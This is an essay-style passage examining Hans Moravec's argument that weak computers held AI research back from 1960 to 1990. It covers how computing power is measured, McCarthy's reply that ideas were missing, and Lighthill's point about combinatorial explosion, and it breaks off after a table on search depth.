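# Did AI research stagnate for lack of computing power?

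## What the argument claims and how computing power is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as proving theorems, understanding speech or finding a way across a room. It became a research field in the 1950s, when electronic computers were already doing the arithmetic of thousands of clerks. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) that pioneers such as John von Neumann and Alan Turing thought people might soon understand thinking well enough to duplicate it.

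Moravec, then at Stanford, also reviewed what the field had achieved by that date. A checkers program could occasionally beat champions. A system from MIT did symbolic algebra and calculus better, in many ways, than most people experienced in them. Other programs obeyed spoken commands from a vocabulary of about a hundred words, or decided whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. Programs did worst at seeing, hearing and common sense, which take people the least effort. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec recalled that around 1980 the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with stereoscopic vision, took five hours to cover 30 metres. Ten years later machines still could not see, hold a conversation or cross an unfamiliar room reliably.

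In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) attributes the stagnation of AI research to slow computers. By his account, general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the machines that ran AI programs stayed near one million instructions per second, about enough to match an insect. He argues that programs on such machines could not do the work of eyes and ears, and that they would improve as soon as researchers got faster hardware.

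### Three claims in one argument

That explanation bundles together a claim about history, a claim about causes and a prediction. Each can fail while the others stand.

The freeze claim is historical, and readers can check it against the machines that laboratories owned. It is that the computers AI researchers used stayed near one MIPS (million instructions per second) from about 1960 to 1990. Moravec's explanation was that budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. *Power and Presence* (1998) puts the price of an AI machine at $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Laboratories also bought more machines, and this dilution absorbed the gains in efficiency, according to Moravec's caption to *The big freeze* (1998), a chart of AI computers. He allowed exceptions for computer chess, oil exploration and intelligence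 gathering, where somebody was willing to pay for the largest computers.

The bottleneck claim is that AI progressed slowly because its computers were too weak. Moravec made this claim long before he drew his chart of the freeze. "The enormous shortage of ability to compute is distorting our work," Moravec (1976) wrote in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. In the same essay he said that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, with embarrassingly little to show for it. He thought a typical research computer was still about a million times less powerful than the human brain. The bottleneck claim therefore doesn't depend on the freeze, since research machines could have become a hundred times more powerful and still fallen short by a factor of ten thousand. The freeze doesn't establish the bottleneck either, because researchers might have had nothing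 good to run on faster machines. Testing the claim requires asking what would have happened with more computing power, and the closest evidence comes from projects that had far more of it than their peers.

The forecasting claim is that AI systems will keep improving at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Moravec estimated that the brain is equivalent to about 100 million MIPS and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s, so the claim implied human-level AI in that decade. The claim could be false even if weak computers did hold back the first thirty years of AI research, since something else may limit progress once computers are fast enough. And if money, data and the number of researchers all rise along with hardware, a forecast based on hardware will fit the record whichever of them causes the progress.

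Two other explanations compete with the bottleneck claim. The first is that the field lacked the right ideas. John McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The second is that programs lacked knowledge. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that many researchers thought their programs failed because they contained too little knowledge, and that somebody would have to encode a huge number of facts.

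### Necessary, sufficient, or setting the pace

Compute is the amount of calculation available to a program or research project. The claim that it was the bottleneck can mean several things. A given amount of compute is necessary for an ability if no program, however clever, could achieve that ability with less. More compute is sufficient if it would produce the ability with existing methods. Compute sets the pace if progress speeds up and slows down with its supply, even though progress also needs other things.

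Moravec's favourite analogy, flight, helps to separate these claims. An aeroplane needs an engine with enough power for its weight, and Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft showed how hard the work is without one. Power is therefore necessary, but it may not be sufficient, because an aeroplane with a strong engine and a bad wing may still crash. And engines limited the pace of progress in aviation only if designers already had workable wings and were waiting for better engines.

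Moravec shifted between these meanings. In 1976 he called processing power "an essential ingredient", which makes it necessary. A few pages later he came close to calling it sufficient, writing that most AI problems already had known brute-force solutions that were impractical on the machines of the time. By 1998 his position was more careful. Under questioning from Hanson, he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received a hundred trillion operations per second overnight, but he thought that under the circumstances of the time computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

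The difference affects what counts as evidence. If someone today writes a program that makes a 1985 computer do something everyone in 1985 thought impossible, then more compute was not strictly necessary for that task. Compute may still have set the pace, if people could only find the program by experimenting on fast machines. If a laboratory has a supercomputer and produces nothing with it, then compute was not sufficient there, but it may still have been necessary.

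### Hand-written programs and programs that learn

How much compute a program needs depends a lot on how it gets its skill. In symbolic AI, the dominant approach until the 1990s, programmers write rules and logical statements, and the program searches through their consequences. A neural network is a program made of many simple units whose connections have numerical strengths. It learns from examples instead of rules written by programmers. When it is shown a picture of a letter, it guesses the letter, and a procedure then adjusts the strengths slightly so that the next guess is closer to the right answer. Other kinds of program can also learn from examples, for instance by adjusting statistical tables.

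Moravec linked these styles to the speed of the machine. At 1 MIPS, he wrote in 1998, the best results came from hand-crafted programs. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many hypotheses with many adjustable numbers, and learning set those numbers better than programmers could. His example was software that reads printed text. At the end of the 1980s, on 10-MIPS computers, this software relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from samples. If he was right, weak hardware slowed AI down and also led researchers to choose methods that suited it, which would partly explain their preference for symbolic AI.

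Training a program means adjusting it on examples, and running it means using the finished result. The two can happen on different computers. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the result into each robot. Running a robot's vision program requires a fast computer, because the program has to keep up with events around the robot. Training requires a large total amount of computation, which is speed multiplied by time. Since training can take weeks, a slower computer can partly make up for its lack of speed by running longer.

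In 1996 EQP, a program that searches for proofs and does not learn, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture that had been open for sixty years. A 1-MIPS machine with enough memory would have needed about 250 weeks for the same search. That was possible in principle in 1980, but few people would tie up a laboratory's computer for nearly five years on a run that might find nothing.

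### What MIPS and FLOP count

An instruction is the smallest command a processor carries out, such as adding two numbers or moving a number from one place in memory to another. A processor's MIPS rating is its clock rate divided by the average number of clock cycles per instruction, and then by a million. A processor that runs at ten million cycles per second and averages ten cycles per instruction is therefore rated at 1 MIPS. The standard 1-MIPS machine is the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, rated it about 150 million times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. At that ratio, the person would need almost five years, working day and night, to match one second of the VAX's work.

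A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 1.3 kilograms of apples by a price of 2.49 per kilogram is one FLOP, and adding the result to the bill is another. People who train neural networks measure the work in FLOP because it consists mostly of such multiplications and additions. MIPS measures speed, like kilometres per hour, while FLOP measures an amount of work, like kilometres. FLOPS, with a final S, usually means FLOP per second. Instructions can't be converted to FLOP at a fixed rate because the ratio depends on the machine and the program.

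Even between two ordinary computers, the instruction count can mislead badly. Jerry Richardson (1987), in *MIPS*, a report for NASA, compared it to the speed of the saw in a sawmill. The owner wants to know how much lumber comes out in a day, and that depends on the feeder belts and the sharpness of the blade as well. Four things in particular get lost:

- Word length, the size of the number that one instruction handles. Some early machines worked on 16 binary digits at a time, enough for a five-digit number, and later ones on 32, enough for nine digits. The shorter machine needs several instructions to add two nine-digit numbers.
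- The instruction set. Some processors offer 200 to 400 different instructions, some of which do a lot of work each, and others offer 30 to 50 simple ones that run faster. One machine at 15 MIPS, Richardson warned, may do the same work as another at 30.
- Memory. The first Macintosh ran at half a MIPS, and so did its successor with four times the memory, but the successor could run larger programs at a tolerable speed. For computer vision this was a serious matter, because a single camera image could fill the memory of a 1-MIPS computer.
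- The test program, or benchmark, and the compiler that translates it into instructions. Richardson cited a software company, Intermetrics, whose compiler made 37 test programs run about two and a half times as fast, on average, as IBM's compiler did on the same IBM computer.

Partly for these reasons, the industry stopped counting instructions but kept the name "MIPS". By the 1980s, a computer's MIPS rating was typically its score on a standard test program divided by the VAX's score, as Nordhaus explained in an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (2002). A computer rated at "100 MIPS" in this sense runs the test 100 times as fast as a VAX, however many instructions it takes. This is a better measure, but it depends on the choice of test.

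Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, objected in the peer commentary on Moravec's 1998 paper that MIPS is very sensitive to the benchmark and the machine's design. He thought it probably works for similar programs on similar machines, but was not convinced that it gives useful information about very different systems. He admitted that nobody had a better measure, and expected the uncertainty to matter less in estimates good only to the nearest power of ten. Moravec replied that his figures for recent machines came from several benchmark suites, which test memory as well as calculation, and that these usually agreed to within a factor of two.

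That answer is fair for computers of the 1990s, and Nordhaus likewise found that modern benchmarks are more or less fixed multiples of one another. But it does not cover the machines of 1960, which those suites never tested. Nordhaus found little documentation and some errors in Moravec's historical data, and went back to the original sources.

How much errors in these ratings matter depends on the claim. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec reckoned it did in the late 1990s, an error of a factor of two moves his forecast by one year, and an error of a factor of ten moves it by a little over three. The contrast between a hundred-thousandfold growth in general computing and almost none in AI would also hold despite errors of that size. The freeze claim is more sensitive to them, because ratings this rough could obscure much of a ninefold gain, such as a laboratory's move from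 a third of a MIPS to three MIPS.

The gap between a machine's rating and the power a program actually received is a bigger source of error. Moravec estimated in 1976 that sharing a laboratory's main computer among its users cut the power available to each of them about tenfold. Writing in a convenient programming language instead of optimal machine code reduced it by another factor of ten, and running the program through an interpreter, which translates it step by step during execution, could reduce it tenfold again. On those figures, a program might get a thousandth of the computer's nominal power. The loss from sharing largely disappeared in the 1980s, when researchers got their own workstations, so the power available to each user could grow roughly tenfold even if the machine's rating stayed at 1 MIPS.

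## Moravec's case that weak computers held AI back

Moravec's argument grew out of his work in the early 1970s on software for stereoscopic vision, which judges distance by comparing pictures taken from different positions. He ran it on Stanford's PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that the machine was far too weak to do even this in real time and also needed much more memory. Doing the work of a whole nervous system had to require still more computing power. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were good enough.

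By 1978 Moravec could describe in detail how slow computers held back his own work. His program steered a vehicle past obstacles using a television camera, and it took several minutes to process each frame. The effect of a change in the program often showed up only after tens of frames, so one test took hours. Many of his ideas for improving the program, including some that needed hardly any programming, would have slowed it by another factor of 10 or 100, so a test would have taken days or weeks. He thought taking pictures more often than every two feet was almost certain to help, but his computer was too slow for him to try it.

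Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, reported that the finished vehicle, the Stanford Cart, needed 10 to 15 minutes of computing for each short move, even on a faster model of the PDP-10 with few other users. An interesting obstacle course took 3 to 5 hours. The battery lasted 5 hours at most, and the computer was free enough only on some nights between 2 and 6 a.m. and on some weekend mornings. He had the complete system working two weeks before the laboratory moved, and managed three full runs. In the outdoor run, slowness caused errors directly, because the program was tracking the edges of shadows, which shifted by up to half a metre between moves as the sun moved.

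Other faults had little to do with speed. The program missed white cardboard obstacles about half the time because their bland surfaces offered few features to track, though it never missed a chair. It also miscalculated the Cart's own position. Moravec traced this to a step that threw out doubtful measurements without using the vehicle's predicted movement, and in retrospect he thought it might count as a trivial bug. When he added the prediction and reran the program on the outdoor pictures, using the same computer, almost all the position errors went away. But he would surely have found the bug sooner if a run had taken five minutes, which was his complaint in 1978. The Cart is decent evidence that slow machines limited the pace of work in robot vision. That evidence comes from one researcher in a part of AI that needs an unusual amount of calculation, and it doesn't show how much computing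 power would match a brain.

### Two routes to a factor of a million

One of two estimates Moravec made in 1976 compares the PDP-10 with human vision. It uses a simple operation that subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings from each point in a picture, so that even areas fade out and edges stand out. In efficient machine code, the PDP-10 took at least 10 seconds to do this to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A million-point picture, about 16 times as large, would take about 160 seconds if it fitted into memory.

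Moravec estimated the computing power of human vision from anatomy. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which he treated as a million picture points, and the eye handles about ten pictures a second. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one simple operation. He therefore supposed that human vision applies a thousand operations to every picture, or 10,000 million-point operations per second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was slower by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec reasoned that a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he divided this figure by ten and rounded it down to 100,000 PDP-10s.

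Moravec's figure of ten seconds is well supported. At about a million instructions per second, it comes to about 150 instructions per point, close to the 100 he used for similar operations in 1998. His factor of a thousand is much less certain, because he derived it from the thickness of the visual cortex by assuming that every slice does as much computation as the retina. If only a tenth of the slices do, the estimate drops tenfold. The discount of ten is only a concession, and McCarthy asked for a larger discount the same month.

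The other estimate compares how fast brains and computers can change state. Moravec defined "compute power" by how many states a machine could be in after its next step. For N equally likely states, it is the base-2 logarithm of N divided by the time the step takes, in bits per second. In one microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 32 instructions on one of 16 registers and one of about 262,000 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possible next states, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec cut this to 8.5 million because the order of instructions often doesn't affect the outcome.

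Moravec then estimated that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which can switch between firing and not firing about once a millisecond. That gives 40 trillion bits per second, "about a million times the maximum power" of the PDP-10. The ratio is 1.5 million using his raw figure for the computer and nearly 5 million using his reduced figure, but he wanted only a rough estimate.

This second calculation is weak because it counts the variety of states a system can reach and ignores whether reaching them accomplishes anything. A box of lamps flickering at random would score well. Moravec later gave up this way of counting. When Anders Sandberg estimated the brain's power from nerve impulses in the 1998 commentary that Hanson opened, Moravec objected that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". The two estimates of 1976 also confirm each other less neatly than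 Moravec suggested when he wrote that he had derived the factor of a million in two ways, since one is for vision and the other is for the whole brain.

People who repeat Moravec's million-fold figure tend to leave out his concession that much of the gap came from using a general-purpose computer. If engineers rewired the PDP-10's components for a single task, they would reach up to a trillion bits per second by his measure, within a factor of 40 of the brain. In the 1978 version he added that one rewired PDP-10 might be enough for the visual operations. But rewiring takes design time, and researchers change their minds every week, so they still needed a million times more power in a form they could program easily.

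### Octopuses and aeroplanes

Moravec drew on evolution and the history of flight to argue that enough computing power would lead to intelligence. A millionfold shortfall in power doesn't by itself show that closing the gap would do so.

Moravec argued that intelligence evolved several times. If so, it can't depend on one freak accident, and engineers should be able to produce it too. Octopuses are molluscs, and their last common ancestor with humans was something like a hydra, a tiny animal with a primitive net of nerves. Yet they evolved large brains and imaging eyes of their own. Moravec described a film in which an octopus, after many failed attempts, pulls the cork out of a fishbowl and eats the lobster inside. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from that of mammals some 300 million years ago, can recognise up to seven objects without counting, while people manage three or four.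 Birds use brain areas that mammals don't have for abilities that mammals owe to the cortex. Moravec also cited whales, elephants and apes as examples of intelligent animals.

Some of Moravec's biological evidence comes from television, but it supports the claim that natural selection, once it has neurons to work with, produces clever behaviour more than once. It doesn't show how hard the same thing is for engineers, because selection had so many attempts. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec put the number at no more than 10^18 "survival experiments", including failures, and called that feasible because engineers had already repeated much of evolution's progress. At one experiment per second, 10^18 of them would take about 30 billion years. His argument therefore requires engineers to be enormously more efficient than selection, and he supports this by comparing their speeds. In *Robots,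 After All*, Moravec (2003) estimated that evolution took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to the brain of a guppy, and that robots made similar progress in about 20 years. At that rate, the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry would take robots about 35 years. This estimate holds only if evolutionary time measures engineering difficulty, a condition Moravec himself stated.

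The 1976 essay also connects evolution to hardware, arguing that evolution and engineers both build small assemblies first and then combine them. This avoids searching for the best arrangement of all the parts at once, since the number of possibilities usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. Thirty yes-or-no choices make about a billion combinations, but an engineer who can settle them in six independent groups of five needs only 6 × 32 = 192 trials. However, the result uses more parts than the best possible design would.

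For Moravec, the quick way to reach intelligence is to start with wasteful programs, which need big computers. A researcher with a small computer has to find economical shortcuts first, in Moravec's words "even where there is no evidence that they exist". On a larger machine, the researcher could run several clumsy schemes, compare them, and use the results to find improvements. Better compilers and mathematical software would speed up the work further, and the clumsy programs would help to improve themselves. This is the best part of his case, and it doesn't depend on the figure of a million, but it does require clumsy schemes worth running. McCarthy called Moravec's claim about known brute-force solutions simply false.

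Moravec made the same argument by analogy with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things can fly long before people managed it. He gave Langley's steam-powered aircraft as an example of flight without enough power. He wrote that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that designers can best refine their wings once they have some experience with bad aeroplanes.

Langley was a poor choice of example, because his full-sized aircraft failed despite having plenty of power. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*, two of his steam-powered models flew well in 1896, one of them for 4,200 feet. The piloted, full-sized aircraft he tried in 1903 had a 120-pound petrol engine that delivered 52 horsepower, but it plunged into the Potomac twice. Just over a week after the second attempt, the Wright brothers flew on 12 horsepower. Peter Jakab, a curator at the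 National Air and Space Museum, explained in Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* that Langley had simply scaled up his models without grasping how much faster the loads on the structure would grow. The aircraft also lacked adequate controls.

The first people to fly an aeroplane had less than a quarter of Langley's engine power but understood everything else better. This fits poorly with the way people now retell Moravec's argument. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025), an essay by a former computer vision researcher that traces a "Compute Theory of Everything" back to Moravec, summarises his 1976 advice as strapping a massive engine to a plank, which is fairly close to what Langley did.

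The Wrights had spent years flying full-sized gliders, which need no engine. Their success supports the more modest part of Moravec's analogy, that people learn to build good machines by trying out imperfect ones. Aircraft designers could do much of this learning without power, but AI researchers had to run a vision program to try it out, and a run on the PDP-10 took hours. On this reading, the analogy is better than the example he chose for it, but it still doesn't show that anyone in 1976 had a design that more computing power would have made work.

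### Why so few researchers complained

Moravec asked why more people didn't see the shortage if it was as obvious as he claimed. In the early days of AI, many had suspected that the machines were too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better hardware would soon make up the difference. Later the subject received little attention. He blamed wishful thinking, a feeling that nobody could do anything about the problem, and fear that funders would cut their support if AI looked impractical.

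He also accused his colleagues of snobbery. He thought many of the most influential wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, and believed that once they found the laws of intelligence, building the machine would be trivial. In his view, they looked down on the idea that the difficulty was scale and complexity, which engineers could gradually overcome. Moravec wondered where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had first searched for the universal laws of rocket construction.

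All this is guesswork about motives, and it wouldn't settle the question even if it were accurate. People can admire physics and still be right that a theory is missing. Moravec gave a kinder and more convincing explanation in 2003. The first computers looked immensely powerful beside human clerks, but the comparison exaggerated their power because people are terrible at arithmetic. We use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times faster than a 1-MIPS computer.

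Reasoning and game-playing programs also reached modest human levels on the machines of the time, so Moravec conceded that it was still defensible in the 1970s to believe that 1 MIPS was enough. Only the few people working on vision and robots ran short of computing power every day.

Moravec's colleagues who wrote theorem provers had not experienced the shortage of computing power that he had, and his calculations about vision gave them little reason to worry. This explains the disagreement well, but it also exposes a gap in his argument. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs as much computing power as vision does, but he had no measurement to support this.

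His account of who was at fault changed too. In 1976 he wrote mainly about attitudes. By 2003 he thought that putting robots on supercomputers might have brought results sooner, "but pointlessly". At best, a mobile robot's computer could replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. In 1978 he had noted that the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the standard PDP-10 and sold for around $10 million, whereas a PDP-10 had cost about half a million new. On these figures, AI's lack of computing power seems to have been due more to a reasonable decision by funders than to timidity among researchers.

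### The ladder, the retina and the thaw

By 1998 Moravec could draw on thirty years of computer vision. He arranged the results as a ladder, in which each step up takes about ten times the computing power:

| Speed | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as in smart bombs and cruise missiles |
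| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Keep a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The lower steps describe machines that worked, but the top step is partly a projection from programs that took about an hour to pick objects out of clutter at 10 MIPS. A computer a thousand times as fast would take under four seconds. This fits Moravec's view because researchers already had a method and lacked the speed to make it useful.

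The ladder doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, though, because the programs improved as well. Moravec reported that in 1992 his own group found tricks that reduced the computation needed for three-dimensional maps by a factor of about a hundred. The resulting program handled more than one camera view per second on 1,000 MIPS. Without those tricks it would have needed about 100,000 MIPS, two steps higher on the ladder.

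Moravec estimated the human brain's computing power by comparing the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, with robot vision programs. The retina detects edges and movements at a million points, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gave Moravec his figure of 100 million MIPS. Comparing the retina with a vision program is a clear improvement on counting switches, because the two do roughly the same job. But scaling the result up by volume assumes that every cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec himself called this "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

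In the commentary with Hanson, Sandberg doubted that the retina, which is flat and highly optimised, could represent the dense three-dimensional cortex. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina, or 1 to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure was therefore too small, but the arithmetic makes it too large.) His own rough estimate, based on impulses travelling between groups of neurons, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended scaling by volume because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than average brain tissue. The estimates run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a factor of ten thousand. Even if computers double in power every year, the highest estimate would be reached about 13 years after the lowest.

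Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue matched the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and Moravec chose the value that made the two numbers agree.

The historical part of the 1998 paper is better evidence. If Moravec is right that the computing power available to AI programs stayed flat for thirty years, it began to rise only around 1990, then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same decade, robots found their way around unfamiliar offices, vehicles drove themselves across whole countries with little help, and programs tracked faces in real time. "Seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting," Moravec wrote. Thirty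 years of flat speed and meagre results, followed by a few years of rapid improvement in both, is roughly what we would expect if weak computers had held AI back.

The thaw is a single case, and faster computers were not the only change during it. The hundredfold reduction in the computation needed for maps dates from 1992. Sensors also improved. Moravec credited a laser scanner from the German company Sick with greatly improving robots' maps in the early 2000s. He also described a learning process that tuned how his mapping program interpreted its cameras. Faster computers made this learning practical, but someone also had to devise the method.

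### How the estimates moved

Moravec gave dates for human-level hardware several times, and they kept receding. His account of 2004 is candid about it:

| When he made the estimate | Basis | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
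| End of the 1970s | As before | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power AI needed grew a hundredfold, and his predicted date moved from the 1980s to about 2030. He attributed the early delays to a lack of money, since no government launched an Apollo programme for AI. That explanation is fair for his first dates, which were conditional on such a programme.

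But he had also misjudged prices. In 1976 Moravec thought that $1,000 would buy, in bulk, a computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and he expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986, or one dollar each. According to his own 1998 figures, 1 MIPS in a cheap personal computer still cost $1,000 in 1990. Bare processors in bulk are cheaper than finished computers, but not a thousand times cheaper. He based his later forecasts on a chart of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, a much firmer basis than the handful of data points he had in 1976.

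## The reply that new ideas were missing

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a conference at Dartmouth College and received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1971, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). His reply to Moravec, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, is a list of short, blunt remarks. He filed it on 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the date on Moravec's essay.

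McCarthy thought that even a billionfold increase in computing power, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for, might not be enough. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. He gave no calculation to support this, and by saying "perhaps" he conceded something on vision, where Moravec's case was strongest. He then granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

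McCarthy denied that more computing power was either necessary or sufficient for human-level AI. He left open that it might determine how fast AI progressed, which is all Moravec was claiming by 1998, so their stated positions were closer than their reputations suggest.

McCarthy also objected to arguing from animals to machines. He wrote that animal minds evolved, and that evolution could not have produced every possible design. If so, a brain shows how much computing power is enough for intelligence, but an engineer might find a mechanism that needs far less.

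Moravec later recalled McCarthy saying, half-jokingly, that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" instead of faster machines. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec said that McCarthy and others had passed this attitude on to generations of students. He considered it a minor reason AI laboratories never got more computing power, much less important than lack of money.

### Running the program slowly

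Moravec claimed that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions. McCarthy replied that someone who knows how to solve a problem and lacks only speed can still show that the solution works by running it once, slowly.

McCarthy used Moravec's figures for a million-point picture. A thousand simple operations at 160 seconds each would take the PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. McCarthy estimated 32,000 seconds, just under nine hours, on the KL-10, a newer model. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A demonstration needs only one picture, although a robot might need ten a second.

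Moravec could have blamed a lack of memory, but a program could have worked around it. He qualified his figure of 160 seconds with "if storage constraints permitted it". The PDP-10 had only about a quarter as many memory locations as the picture had points, so even with four points packed into each location, the picture would have filled nearly all of the memory. However, a simple operation uses only a point and its surroundings, so a program could have kept the picture on a disk and processed it in strips. A smaller picture would also have done, since people have little trouble recognising a chair in a picture of 256 by 256 points. A picture of that size would have fitted easily in memory and taken 10 seconds per operation, or less than three hours for all thousand operations.

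Lack of memory is a better explanation than lack of speed for the limits on whatever a vision program does after these simple operations. Moravec told Hanson that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and a terabyte is nearly a million times what the PDP-10 could address. Letting a program run longer doesn't help if the machine has no room to store the knowledge it needs.

A more serious reply is that researchers would have needed many runs. McCarthy's 44 hours is the time needed to run a program that already works. Nobody knew which thousand operations to apply, and a programmer would have had to find out by trying. If that took a thousand runs, it would have taken five years on the PDP-10 and one year on the KL-10.

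The total can be much larger for a program that learns. Suppose it has to process 10,000 pictures ten times each and adjust itself after every run. Those 100,000 runs would take about five centuries on the PDP-10 and one century on the KL-10. These numbers are illustrative, and a learning program might need much less work per picture. Still, a researcher could have had the right learning method in 1976 and failed McCarthy's test.

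But that researcher wouldn't have known that the method worked, and "known" was Moravec's word. McCarthy was right that nobody in 1976 had a finished vision program that needed only a faster machine. The test doesn't show why nobody had one, and slow machines could be part of the reason.

Moravec changed little in his 1978 version after these remarks. McCarthy had disputed the claim that humans are "probably" not the most intelligent animals individually, and Moravec softened "probably" to "perhaps". But he kept a speculation about battles of wits between sperm whales and squid, which McCarthy had called far out, and he kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions word for word.

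### What McCarthy thought was missing

McCarthy still held this view three decades later, writing in *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Programmers have since tested part of this claim by writing new software for old machines.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy complained that the field lacked a fully general way to represent information about the world in a computer, and that researchers often struggled to do this even for a narrow subject. A program also had to pick out the few relevant facts from all the facts it stored, and split a problem into parts that it could work on almost separately.

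One of his later examples shows why faster computers may not help with this kind of difficulty. In ordinary logic, adding a new fact never removes an old conclusion. If a program is given the rule that all birds can fly, and is then told that penguins are birds that can't, it contains a contradiction, and a faster computer would only reach that contradiction sooner. Avoiding this took a new idea, "non-monotonic" reasoning, which researchers have developed since the 1970s. It lets a program assume that a bird flies and withdraw that conclusion when told that the bird is a penguin.

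McCarthy wrote in 2007 that whenever computers need a lot of computation to do as well as people, the program's designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting computation for understanding. He compared computer chess tournaments to races between fruit flies that geneticists had bred to win. He thought people play Go, a board game with many more possible moves than chess, by dividing the board into local situations, analysing each one and then considering how they interact. Programs couldn't do this, and still played very badly in 2007.

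This rule assumes that people do such tasks with little computation, which Moravec disputed. He told Hanson that McCarthy and other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to get full intelligence from the conscious surface of human thought. If the unconscious part needs trillions of operations per second, as he believed, then writing a program that uses as many to recognise a face isn't a sign of ignorance.

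The rule is also hard to refute. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions, and nobody had programmed it to divide the board in McCarthy's way. By his rule, this success would be more evidence that its designers lacked understanding. They may have, but since the program won anyway, their lack of understanding no longer explains why machines can't do something.

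### The combinatorial explosion

A different argument against relying on faster machines came from Britain, where AI researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for their own PDP-10. The Science Research Council, which funded them, wanted an outside opinion on the field and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids. His survey, which opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), damaged British funders' confidence in AI for almost a decade.

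Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, which he called the combinatorial explosion. If a program has to find a sequence of steps and has b options at each step, there are b^d possible sequences of d steps. With ten options at each step, a program that can examine a billion sequences can look nine steps ahead. On a computer a thousand times as fast, it can examine a trillion sequences and look twelve steps ahead. In general, a machine s times as fast adds log(s)/log(b) steps, however far the program could already look.

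| Options at each step | Steps ahead with a billion sequences | With a machine 1,000 times faster | With a machine 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 30 | about 40 | about 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 30 | about 6 | about 8 | about 10 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

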